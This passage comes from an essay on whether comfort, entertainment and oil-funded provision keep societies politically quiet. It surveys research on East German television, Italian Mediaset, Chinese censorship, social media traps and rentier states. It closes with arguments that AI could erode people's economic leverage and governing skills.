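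Stegmann's explanation is that visitors and hosts could exchange views and compare how they lived. An aunt from Hamburg could answer questions about her rent, and her relatives could judge whether to believe her. Studies of other moments in East German history found similar results. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, in *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, studied the uprising of June 1953, which observers at the time blamed on an American radio station in Berlin. They found no sign that its broadcasts spread the protests and suspect that social ties did. *Diffuse Social Movement Organizations as Focal Points for Novel Demands Under Repression* (2025) reports that in 1989 and 1990, places with an early branch of the opposition group Neues Forum were more likely to take up the demand for reunification.

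If personal ties and local groups matter this much, entertainment might keep people quiet more by replacing time with other people than by improving their mood. East Germans watched a lot of television, but they also had colleagues, relatives and congregations they trusted. Kern and Hainmueller's survey cannot show what would have happened if television had kept them from seeing these people.

### Did entertainment keep voters at home?

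Television drew some Americans away from voting, according to the economist Matthew Gentzkow. In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), he compared American cities that got television years apart, mainly because of the Second World War and a later freeze on new licences. Turnout fell more where television arrived earlier, and the effect was large enough to explain between a quarter and a half of the total decline since the 1950s.

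Gentzkow thinks that television reduced turnout mainly by drawing people away from newspapers and radio, which covered politics more thoroughly. The drop was largest in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered and television largely ignored. This pattern is hard to explain if television simply made people too comfortable to vote, since that would probably have reduced turnout just as much in presidential years.

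The political scientist Markus Prior added in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005) that the effect depends on how much choice viewers have. When there were only a few channels, all of them showed news in the early evening, and people who would rather have watched a comedy saw some of it anyway. Cable and the internet let them avoid it. Prior found that people who preferred entertainment then knew less about politics and voted less, while people who preferred news knew more and voted more. Average turnout can hide this change. Suppose 100 people each have a 60 percent chance of voting. If the chance rises to 80 percent for 50 of them and falls to 40 percent for the other 50, 60 people will still vote on average. But the second group now has much less influence than the first, and candidates have less reason to care what it wants.

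Newer media may be changing this again. Fisman, Li and Miao (2026), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, point out that short-video platforms such as TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin, mix political clips with leisure clips. Someone who opens the app for cooking videos may see more politics than a cable viewer who watches only film channels, although whoever controls the feed can influence which political views she sees.

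Turnout in the United States also recovered. In 2020 about two-thirds of eligible Americans voted, the highest share since 1900, even though they had far more to watch than people did in 1960. Television may well have lowered turnout, but the drop was not permanent.

Italy offers a test of entertainment television without news. In the early 1980s the businessman Silvio Berlusconi assembled a private network, later called Mediaset, by taking over local stations. Light entertainment and films filled about 90 percent of its airtime, and it had no news programmes until 1991. The public broadcaster, RAI, gave more than half of its airtime to news and education. Mediaset reached about half the population with a good signal by 1985 and nearly everyone by 1990.

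In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018) studied whether towns that got entertainment TV first later voted differently. A strong signal could just mean that a town was near a big city, so they accounted for how strong each town's signal would have been on flat ground and compared towns within the same small area. The remaining differences in signal strength came mostly from hills that blocked the signal. Berlusconi entered politics only a few months before the 1994 election, so it is unlikely that anyone placed the transmitters with that election in mind.

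Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, won about 0.85 percentage points more of the vote in 1994 in towns where Mediaset's 1985 signal was one standard deviation stronger. Durante and his co-authors estimate that without Mediaset's entertainment in the 1980s, Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer of the 463 district seats it contested with its main rival. The effect lasted for five elections, the last in 2008. It disappeared in 2013, when the same towns gave about half a percentage point more of the vote to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party that voters generally saw as leaning left.

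Entertainment changed how people voted, but turnout did not fall in any of these elections, and in 2013 it was slightly higher where Mediaset had arrived early. Most Italians voted (turnout was about 86 percent in 1994), so these elections were a poor test of whether entertainment stops people from voting.

Other forms of participation did suffer, but only among people who were under ten in 1985. A signal one standard deviation stronger made them about 15 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics as adults, and about 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association, party or union. They also scored lower on numeracy and literacy tests. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on small groups within larger surveys, though tests of more than a million military conscripts also found slightly lower scores. People over 55 voted for Berlusconi more as well, but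 apparently because they had grown attached to the network and later watched its news, which favoured him.

This is some of the best evidence that entertainment can have the lasting effect Tocqueville worried about. A few extra years of game shows in childhood seem to have made people less likely to join organizations decades later, long after everyone had the same channels. Yet these early viewers did not become content with how Italy was run. They were more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote, and they supported newcomers who promised to get rid of the old parties. A society full of such voters might be badly governed, but its politics could still change.

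### What people read when nobody stops them

In a comfortable society with a free press, criticism of the government would be easy to find, but people might not look for it. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) tested this in China, where the government blocks many foreign news sites. The researchers gave university students in Beijing a free tool for getting around the block, worth $25 a month, and recorded which foreign sites they visited over eighteen months.

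Accounts of the experiment give different sample sizes. Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students, but 331 already used a tool to bypass censorship, which left 1,476 to randomise. Of the 1,807 recruited, 1,372 completed the final survey. The article's introduction gives the sample as 1,800 students, while SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, gives it as roughly 1,400.

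Two-thirds of the 1,476 students received the tool. Among recipients who got no encouragement beyond six reminders, only 53 percent switched it on, while 86 percent of the students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video-streaming service activated it within a week. Regular users of the tool spent over an hour a day on foreign websites, but mostly on sites like Google and YouTube, and fewer than 5 percent of them often visited foreign news sites.

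Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read the news. They first sent newsletters about blocked news sites for two months, with almost no effect. They then ran four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*, and paid $2.50 for each correct answer. Students who had both the tool and the quizzes began spending 5.6 minutes a week on the site. For the remaining fourteen months, after the payments stopped, they still spent about four minutes a week more there than students who had received only the tool. At the end, about 23 percent of these students paid to keep their access.

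Because of what they read, they knew more about events that the Chinese media had censored, trusted their government less and were more likely to plan to study abroad. They also said they were more willing to act to bring about change, although saying so in a survey takes much less courage than joining a protest.

Chen and Yang conclude that the students had ignored foreign news because they underestimated its value, not because they were afraid or had no interest in politics. Part of their evidence against fear is that most students used the tool to watch pornography, even though they knew someone was logging their visits. This is not very convincing, since a student may reasonably think the state cares more about politics than about pornography. The lasting effect of the quizzes is better evidence, because $2.50 would hardly have overcome a serious fear.

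The experiment offers evidence both for and against soft lock-in. The students had the means to inform themselves and did not use them, much like the comfortable country's citizens with their free press. But a few dollars and a few minutes were enough to start a lasting habit. Their indifference was easy to overcome, which is a reason to try similar encouragement in any society that seems to have lost interest in politics.

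But someone would have to provide that encouragement. When one student knew about a censored event because she read foreign news, her roommate became only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang calculate that this effect is too small for news to spread from the few students who seek it out to the rest. If every student received both the tool and the encouragement, all of them would become informed. A comfortable society might therefore stay uninformed for a long time even though its members could easily learn more.

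### Distraction by the state

The Chinese government also tries to direct people's attention. In 2017 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts analysed leaked emails from a district propaganda office, which contained tens of thousands of social media posts that government workers had written while posing as ordinary users. They estimated that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year. They also found that the workers changed the subject by praising China, its history and its symbols, often in large bursts when officials feared unrest. The workers almost never argued with critics, although most outsiders had assumed that they did.

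Their earlier work on censorship found a similar priority. The censors deleted posts that might lead to collective action, including some that supported the government, but left up much harsh criticism. The government seems to worry more about people acting together than about what they think.

The posts, like Fronto's praise for the Roman games, are evidence that rulers believe distraction works. King, Pan and Roberts did not measure whether the posts calm anyone. China also imprisons people for organising, so if distraction works there, it may work only because people know they could be imprisoned if they persist. A government that relied on distraction alone would be taking a bigger risk than China does.

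### When the same device organises protest

Phones entertain people, as television does, but also let them talk to each other. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya combined maps of mobile internet coverage with surveys from 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. As coverage spread, people approved of their government less and were more likely to think it was corrupt. The effect appeared only where the state did not censor the internet, and it was larger where the state censored the traditional press. In Europe, populist parties gained votes as coverage grew. The same phones also carried games and videos, so for the average user the political effect of information must have outweighed any calming effect of entertainment.

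In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova estimate that a 10 percent increase in users of the Russian social network VK raised the number of people who joined the protests of 2011 by 19 percent. VK's founder was a student in St Petersburg, and his fellow students spread the network to their home towns. The researchers could therefore compare towns that sent students there when he was studying with towns that sent them a few years earlier or later.

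VK also raised support for the government. The researchers conclude that it helped protesters coordinate rather than giving people new reasons to protest. The same network could make the average user a little happier with the government while making it easier for the unhappy minority to meet. Under Granovetter's threshold model, a slightly more contented crowd may still riot if its members can see each other better. An AI companion that entertains each person alone would not show them what others are doing.

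Taking entertainment away can also bring people into politics. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, whose research Chen and Yang cite, studied China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014. Users who wanted their photographs back obtained tools to get around the block, then used them to visit other forbidden sites, such as Twitter, for the first time. The reaction was far larger in Nepal in September 2025, when the government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Young people were already angry about corruption and the way politicians' children displayed their wealth. Four days after the ban, they filled the streets of Kathmandu, and police killed at least 19 people. The prime minister resigned the next day, and protesters then used the chat platform Discord to discuss who should lead an interim government.

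The ban only triggered the protests in Nepal, and it took away a means of communication as well as amusement. But Nepal and Marienberg suggest that people who seem absorbed in their screens can still protest. As with welfare cuts, a government is in danger when it withdraws something people have come to expect. A government that never cut off entertainment would avoid this danger, and none of these cases shows how long its citizens would stay quiet.

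### Using something you wish did not exist

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) shows why people can use a product heavily without liking it. Companies often treat heavy use as proof that people like a product, but members of a society could spend five hours a day on AI-made entertainment and still be unhappy with it.

They asked more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake, to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students first said how much they would want in return for leaving alone while everyone else stayed. They then named a price for leaving if the other participants at their university had been asked to leave too. Finally, they said how much they would want, or would pay, for all the participants to leave, themselves included. The researchers promised to carry out the mass departure if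 they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Active users gave these answers on average:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Wanted for leaving if the others were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user would therefore demand $55 to give the app up alone but pay $24 to be rid of it together with everyone else. Economists usually measure a product's benefit by the first figure, which assumes that people without it lose nothing when others use it. Bursztyn and his co-authors drop this assumption. If a world without TikTok counts as zero, using it while others do is worth −$24, and being the only one without it is $55 worse, or −$79. The student stays on TikTok because −$24 is better than −$79, even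 though she would prefer a world without it.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason TikTok users gave for staying. On average, users would pay $24 to have the platform removed. Non-users disliked it even more, and including them raises the average to $43.

When the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, users wanted to keep them for everyone, which suggests that the students weren't just expressing dislike of technology companies or enjoying the thought of other people putting down their phones. A more serious limitation is that only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to give up an app for a month may like it less than others do. Participants also put the chance that the Instagram departure would happen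 at only about 45 percent. Those who thought it more likely were even more eager for it, so doubt probably made the platforms look better than they are.

A trap of this kind could keep a society as it is without either repression or contentment. Usage figures would show nearly everyone taking part every day. Few people would leave, because anyone who left alone would lose her friends' company and gain nothing. Hirschman worried that when leaving is easy, the people who would have complained leave instead. Here leaving is so hard that people stay, but they may still not complain, since each of them can see that everyone else is using the product too. A company can strengthen the trap without improving its product, by making life worse for people who don't use it. Bursztyn and his co-authors give the example of iPhones, which show messages from other brands in green, so that everyone in a conversation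 can see who doesn't own one.

People caught in such a trap can get out together if their political institutions work. In December 2025, Australia barred children under sixteen from holding accounts on the main social media platforms, so a child there who has no account is less likely to be the only one in class without one. The American students had no such law, but they could have campaigned for one.

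## What happens when a state can provide for people without needing them?

Nearly everyone in the studies of welfare and entertainment lived under a government that needed them to work or pay taxes. A government funded by oil and gas can manage with much less of either. A small workforce, often largely foreign, can earn most of the country's export income, and the government can then give citizens jobs, housing and cheap petrol while asking for little in return. These states are the closest existing case of rulers providing generously for people whose work they could do without. But most of them also imprison their critics, which makes it hard to separate the effects of comfort from those of coercion.

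### The rentier state

In 1970 the economist Hussein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, used the term "rentier state" for a country whose government receives substantial rents from foreigners. A rent is income far above what it costs to produce the thing sold, as when a barrel of oil that costs $10 to pump sells for $70. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a 1987 book. Beblawi added that the state must receive the money directly, and that only a few people may help earn it while the majority distribute or spend it. By this definition an oil exporter is usually a rentier state and a coffee exporter is not, since growing coffee takes many workers and most of the income goes to private growers. A government that relies on income from AI systems might also qualify.

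The theory is mainly about leverage. A ruler who needs taxes has to bargain with the people who pay them, which is a common explanation for the rise of parliaments in England and France. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that the discovery of oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants who had traditionally held influence. But the political scientist John Waterbury doubts that taxation ever worked this way in the Middle East, where he argues that heavy taxes caused revolts but not demands for democracy. If he is right, most of the region never had such a bargain for oil to end.

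### How Ross tested the theory

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, drew on earlier case studies to identify three ways oil wealth might hinder democracy. First, governments may use low taxes and high spending to relieve pressure for accountability, and may keep independent groups from forming. Second, they may spend oil money on soldiers and police. Third, a country may get rich without the changes in education and work that make people elsewhere better able to demand democracy. Only low taxes and high spending make people comfortable. Repression would rule out soft lock-in, and the missing social changes affect people's ability to make demands more than their wish to.

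Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, measuring oil wealth by fuel exports as a share of GDP and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. He also accounted for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. A one standard deviation increase in fuel exports, about 14 percent of GDP, was associated with a democracy score 0.49 points lower five years later. For a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait, where fuel exports were 46 percent of GDP in 1995, the corresponding drop was about 1.5 points.

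Oil's estimated damage to democracy was greater in poor countries. Suppose a country of twenty million people starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year. Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income was $800 per person beforehand, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. This partly reflects how he built the model, in which extra income makes countries more democratic, at different rates for poor and rich ones. Still, the pattern fits Norway and Britain, where oil has done no visible harm to democracy.

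Ross tested the channels by adding a measure of each to the model. If oil works by lowering taxes, for instance, its estimated effect should shrink once the model includes taxes.

| Possible channel | What Ross measured | Oil's estimated effect once included |
|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | Share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes | 17% smaller |
| High spending | Government consumption as a share of GDP | 7% smaller |
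| Fewer independent groups | Size of government relative to the economy | Unchanged |
| Repression | Military spending as a share of GNP | 6% smaller |
| Repression | Soldiers as a share of the labour force | 7% larger |

The results for social change were less conclusive. Countries with more people in industrial jobs were more democratic, but there was little evidence that oil kept people out of those jobs. Schooling and life expectancy made no clear difference.

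Most of oil's effect therefore remained unexplained, and high spending accounted for very little of it. The measures were crude, though. Government consumption includes salaries and purchases but leaves out cash payments and subsidies, which make up much of what citizens of oil states receive. Military budgets are a poor guide to policing at home, since a government may be arming against its neighbours. Ross called the evidence on the channels suggestive. The effect of taxes also disappeared when he allowed for a delay of two or three years, so people seem to react to a tax increase immediately or not at all.

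### The dispute over oil and democracy

Countries with oil may differ from countries without it in ways nobody has measured. One remedy is to follow each country over time and see whether it becomes less democratic as its oil income grows. Ross reported in a footnote that when he tried a version of this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made such comparisons in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of them and to rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They also found no harm to democracy from oil in tests on 163 countries.

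Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed with Haber and Menaldo about most of the period, but not about the years since roughly 1980. There was hardly any oil production for most of those two centuries. In 1949 only four countries produced more than $100 worth per person in 2007 dollars, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments took over their assets or forced them to accept worse terms. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If oil protects rulers by giving them money, we should expect little effect before governments received much of it.

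From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at nearly the same rate, about 1.7 percent a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.70 percent a year for countries without significant oil and 1.56 percent for those with it. For countries that produced more than $500 of oil per person, it was only 0.74 percent. At that rate, a country would still have about a 52 percent chance of becoming democratic within a century, so these figures are evidence of a long delay rather than lock-in.

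Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country comparisons had no control group. If an oil state's democracy score rises from 30 to 40 while similar countries without oil go from 40 to 65, oil may have held it back even though its score improved. This criticism of those comparisons is fair, but Haber and Menaldo also compared oil states with their neighbours, so the disagreement is mostly about whether oil's effect changed around 1980.

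The evidence for that change is good, but the size of the effect depends on when the change is dated. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about one point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Expropriations peaked several years earlier, between 1973 and 1976, and Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they can't prove the takeovers caused the change. Their explanation for the delay is that oil money helped autocrats withstand the wave of democratisation that reached much of the world in the 1980s and 1990s.

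A newer objection, from Waldner and Smith's *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, is that the way sovereign states formed on the Arabian Peninsula makes oil look more harmful than it is. In a hypothetical group of ten small monarchies, five have oil, five do not, and none would ever have become democratic. The five with oil become independent countries, while larger neighbours absorb four of the others. A researcher comparing the world's countries would then find five oil-rich autocracies in the region and only one without oil, even though oil had no effect on how any of them was governed. After correcting for this kind of bias, Waldner and Smith find that oil's effect on the survival of autocracies is negligible. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), they trace what others had taken for a global effect to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa.

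Ross's original figures give them some support. When he controlled for whatever was peculiar to the seven states of the peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 percent, though it remained statistically significant. The Gulf monarchies come closest to soft lock-in, so it matters a good deal if the statistics are least reliable there.

### What happens when the oil runs down

Declining oil production also lets researchers test whether people who have lived under an oil-funded government for decades can still challenge it. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries from ten years before their production peaked to twenty years after. Before the peak, the countries' democracy scores moved in line with the group's average. Fifteen years after it, the scores were about nine points out of 100 above that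 trend. The gain was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980 and perhaps 20 for the larger producers among them, though there were only six of these.

Pro-democracy protests and competition in elections began to grow around the peak and kept growing for six or seven years. Government revenue fell by about 10 percent of GDP over the first decade. State violence stayed at roughly its earlier level for ten years and then declined, so a collapse in repression can't explain the early protests. More likely, governments had less to spend on keeping people satisfied, or they looked weaker.

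This is some of the best evidence against the idea that quiet under a generous state becomes irreversible. It tracks the same countries over time, so Waldner and Smith's objection applies to it less directly. However, the sample includes countries that produced only a few barrels per person a year, including Denmark, which was already a democracy. Many of these populations had never received anything like what Saudi or Kuwaiti citizens receive. Even after their peaks, the oil producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

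A fall in the price of oil has a less uniform effect. Vlaskamp, in *Pathways to instability*, examined 29 oil states during the 1980s, when the price fell from almost $37 a barrel in 1980 to below $20. The countries that became unstable all depended heavily on oil but had little of it per person. Each also had extensive patronage, generous public services or considerable political freedom. Generous services could therefore contribute to unrest once the money ran short, as with welfare cuts in Europe. Countries with a great deal of oil per person avoided instability. Vlaskamp's method classes each country as either having or lacking each condition, so a country just over a threshold counts the same as one far above it, but the contrast is plausible because a rich enough government can keep paying until the price recovers.

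### Saudi Arabia and Kuwait in 2011

In February and March 2011, after protesters had brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced new spending worth about $130 billion. The total, to be spread over several years, was roughly a quarter of the previous year's GDP. It was to pay for 500,000 homes, unemployment benefits, a higher minimum wage for state employees, two months' extra salary, and 60,000 new jobs at the Interior Ministry, which ran the police.

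That ministry banned all demonstrations on 5 March, and senior clerics declared protest un-Islamic. Activists had called for a "day of rage" on 11 March. Police filled the streets of Riyadh. Khaled al-Johani came out alone, told foreign journalists that he wanted freedom, and spent more than a year in detention. In the oil-producing east, where much of the country's Shia minority lives, people protested anyway and police fired on them.

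No one can tell from this how much the money contributed to the calm in Riyadh, because a new job at the Interior Ministry benefited the man who got it but also threatened anyone he might arrest. The country has not become a clearer case since. *Blood Oil*, an essay in the magazine Kapitál, describes a monarchy where political opposition is effectively impossible and dissent is a crime. Saudi Arabia is therefore not a case of soft lock-in, which requires comfort without coercion.

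Kuwait is a useful comparison because its citizens were at least as well provided for but had an elected parliament and more freedom to criticise the government. In January 2011 the emir announced a gift of 1,000 dinars, then about $3,600, to every citizen, along with free basic food for more than a year. That November, protesters angry about corruption forced their way into parliament, and the prime minister resigned less than two weeks later. In October 2012, tens of thousands of people marched against the emir's changes to the voting rules.

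If comfort had been the main reason Riyadh stayed quiet, Kuwait should have been even quieter. Two countries can't settle the matter, but the comparison suggests that much of the quiet in Saudi Arabia came from fear, or from the lack of any institution through which protest might succeed. Most of the Kuwaiti protesters wanted a different prime minister and a fair election. Like the crowds in the Roman circus, they were not trying to remove their rulers. Even these limited demands have since become harder to press, because in 2024 a new emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

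The Saudi spending is also consistent with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which an elite that faces no threat pays nothing. The king did not need most of his citizens' taxes, and foreigners did much of the country's work. He paid because citizens might still revolt, and he paid most when revolt seemed most likely. The Gulf states show that a state can keep providing for people after it stops needing them as workers and taxpayers, but not that it would do so once they could no longer threaten the ruler.

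Qatar and the United Arab Emirates don't provide for everyone who lives there. Only about a tenth of residents are citizens. Both countries depend on foreign workers, who do most of the jobs but receive few of the benefits, have almost no political rights and risk deportation if they strike. Citizens live comfortably even though the country could do without their work.

### Norway's institutions and Alaska's dividend

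Norway had its constitution by 1814, parliamentary government by 1884 and votes for both men and women by 1913. Oil companies made the first major find in its waters in 1969. By then Norwegians had parties, unions, courts and a civil service that were all used to dealing with powerful companies. More than three-quarters of eligible voters still turn out in national elections.

Statistical evidence suggests that Norway is not just a lucky exception. Using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, Wiens, Poast and Clark found in *The Political Resource Curse* that greater dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Still, having democratic institutions first does not guarantee that they will last. When Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, Venezuelans had been electing their governments since 1958. After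 a strike at the state oil company in 2002 and 2003, he dismissed about 18,000 of its employees, which gave him much closer control over oil revenue. He and his successor then used that revenue to help dismantle the checks on their power.

*Oil “Rents” and Political Development* lists research suggesting that the harm from oil also depends on whether ownership is public or private, and on how capable the administration was beforehand. But public ownership alone can't explain the difference between Norway and Venezuela, because the Norwegian state also owns its oil. It owns about two-thirds of the largest company extracting that oil too, and taxes oil profits at 78 percent. Norway puts its oil income into a fund that publishes its holdings, and parliament decides how much the government may spend. Since 2017 the guideline has been about 3 percent of the fund's value a year. A minister who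 wanted to use the money to reward supporters would need approval from parliament, which could refuse.

Norway is a poor test of what happens when a state stops needing its people, because Norwegians have kept their leverage, partly by choosing not to live off oil revenue. Most of them still work and pay high taxes. In most recent years, transfers from the country's oil fund have covered only about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget. Norway also depended less on fuel exports, which were 13 percent of its GDP in 1995, compared with 34 percent in Saudi Arabia.

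Alaska went further towards living off its oil revenue. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, three years after the pipeline from its main oil field opened, and it has no state sales tax. Voters had created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the oil revenue, and in 1982 the state began paying residents an equal yearly dividend from the fund. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, wanted to give residents a personal reason to protect the fund from politicians.

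Alaskans have taken that role seriously. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83 percent opposed letting the government spend part of the fund's earnings. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the dividend to help close a deficit. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the office after promising to pay it in full. He then cut deeply into the university and other services, and opponents started a campaign to recall him. Like the American pensioners who organised to protect Social Security, these residents were politically active because they had something to defend. Their activity also made it harder to bring back taxes.

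Alaska's politics depend on more than the dividend. Its residents vote in federal elections, pay federal taxes and can use federal courts, so no governor could use oil money to rule without them. The payment is also far too small to live on.

Much depends on whether people receive provision as a right or as a favour. King Abdullah announced his spending by decree, and the recipients had no vote on it and no independent way to challenge it. Bahrain's rulers went further. Between 2012 and 2019 they stripped hundreds of people, including political opponents, of their citizenship and with it their claim to public services. An Alaskan who criticises the governor receives the same dividend as everyone else, but her claim to it is weaker than many residents had assumed. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve the money for the dividend each year, and in 2025 lawmakers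 set it at $1,000, the same as the first payment in 1982 despite four decades of inflation. The dividend's only dependable protection is that residents can vote those lawmakers out.

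## Why might AI make the condition last?

Comfortable political orders have so far either ended or kept some way of changing. Oil wells ran down, governments cut benefits, and people who had been quiet for decades went on strike or gathered in public squares to protest. This record is evidence against soft lock-in only if the causes of past change continue. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in a single slot.

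AI might make soft lock-in last by removing some of the causes of political change. It could make people's work unnecessary, let their skills decay, keep an institution's goals fixed, or settle complaints before people discover that they share them. The argument for each of these has at least one doubtful step.

### Lost leverage

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They think it may matter more that these systems need people to do the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars. A ruler who cared little for his subjects still had reason to pay for schools if he needed literate workers and willing soldiers. The importance of this dependence is easy to miss because every modern economy has had it.

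The state's dependence on its citizens could end gradually. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Once a task looks likely to be automated, young people stop training for it and employers stop teaching it, which makes automation necessary sooner. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century. If that share fell towards zero, people would have to live on investments, redistribution or a basic income. The state would get most of its revenue from AI and have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

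People might get much richer in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 and all of it goes to people. If it grows to 10,000 and people receive 5 percent, they have 500, five times as much as before. But they don't direct the other 95 percent, which might go into vast computing centres for purposes nobody chose. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are livelier than ever but have little influence in the countries around them.

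Redistribution could make the loss of influence worse. If the state taxes AI profits and shares out the money, people who could once pressure the state by withholding taxes will instead depend on it for payments that it can take away.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument in 2025, which they called "the intelligence curse" after the resource curse that some researchers see in oil states. They argue that if governments and companies earn their income from AI instead of from people's work, they have little incentive to invest in people. Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy, so the comparison is open to the same dispute. It may also understate the problem, since an oil state still needs human officials and police, and AI might replace both.

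*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, develops this last point. It uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of social power into economic, ideological, military and political power. In the past, people who lost some of one kind of power could often use another. When rich elites captured a parliament, for example, ordinary people could still win concessions by threatening unrest. AI could weaken ordinary people in all four areas at once, leaving them no other power to make up for the loss.

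The hardest question on this route is still why an elite facing no threat would keep people comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. People might stay comfortable if supporting them became cheap enough. In the example above, cutting people off would free only 5 percent of output, so a mildly benevolent government might never do it, though one competing with a rival for electricity might want that 5 percent very much.

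Much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument that protest would fail relies on AI-run security forces predicting unrest and stopping it early. That would be repression, so a soft version needs another explanation for why people who can still vote, and have no police to fear, don't use their votes to regain influence. Kulveit and colleagues answer that politicians would rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Voting would then change less than it used to, because the people in office would no longer know how to govern without the systems.

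### Lost capacity

Skills fade when people stop using them. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects this to happen to decision-making once people hand enough decisions to AGI. In earlier technological changes, firms adopted machines because they were efficient, workers lost the skills the machines replaced, and the firms then depended on the machines because nobody could do the job without them.

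Kim, Lee and colleagues extend the argument from individuals to societies and nations in *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They use "AI lock-in" to mean excessive reliance that leaves people less able to function without AI. Such reliance could cause lock-in in Finnveden's sense, but it is not the same thing. They worry especially about a service failure or a geopolitical conflict that cuts off access. In the comfortable country the systems might never fail, so nobody would find out which skills they had lost.

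Losing a single skill may not matter much. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) contrasts the loss of mental arithmetic to calculators with a broader loss of connected abilities such as reasoning, writing and judgment. Calculators are reliable and their users' mistakes usually do little harm, whereas language models still make mistakes in all these areas. Better models would weaken this objection to relying on them, but the political problem would remain. A person can see that a budget favours the wrong people without being able to do long division, but perhaps not without ever having had to weigh one group's claims against another's.

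Designers might also leave out the controls that people would need to take over from AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives the examples of cars without steering wheels and industrial control systems without human interfaces. If a tax system were built this way, a parliament could retrain tax officials and they would still be unable to run it.

### A model of decaying institutions

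Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate how long such decay would take. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention push dramatic events to the top of people's feeds, and governments respond to whatever is most visible. They keep moving analysts from slow-moving problems to emergencies, and eventually those analysts leave. The government then hands more decisions to AI because its remaining staff are slow and inexpert by comparison.

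Let *C* be human capacity, meaning an institution's ability to contest and change what the AI recommends, and let *D* be the share of decisions it delegates. Each year:

*C*(*t* + 1) = *C*(*t*) × [1 − *δ* × *D*(*t*) − *α* × *U*(*t*)]

Here *U* is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 if it doesn't. The constant *δ* is the yearly loss from delegation, which Sahoo sets at 8 percent, and *α* is the yearly loss from disuse, which Sahoo sets at 9 percent. Delegation depends in turn on *S*, the degree to which AI amplifies dramatic events, and on how little capacity is left:

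*D*(*t*) = *f*[*S*(*t*), 1/*C*(*t*)]

Delegation (*D*) rises when *S* rises or capacity (*C*) falls, although Sahoo gives no formula for *f*. More delegation then reduces capacity further, and in the limit *D* approaches 1 and *C* approaches 0.

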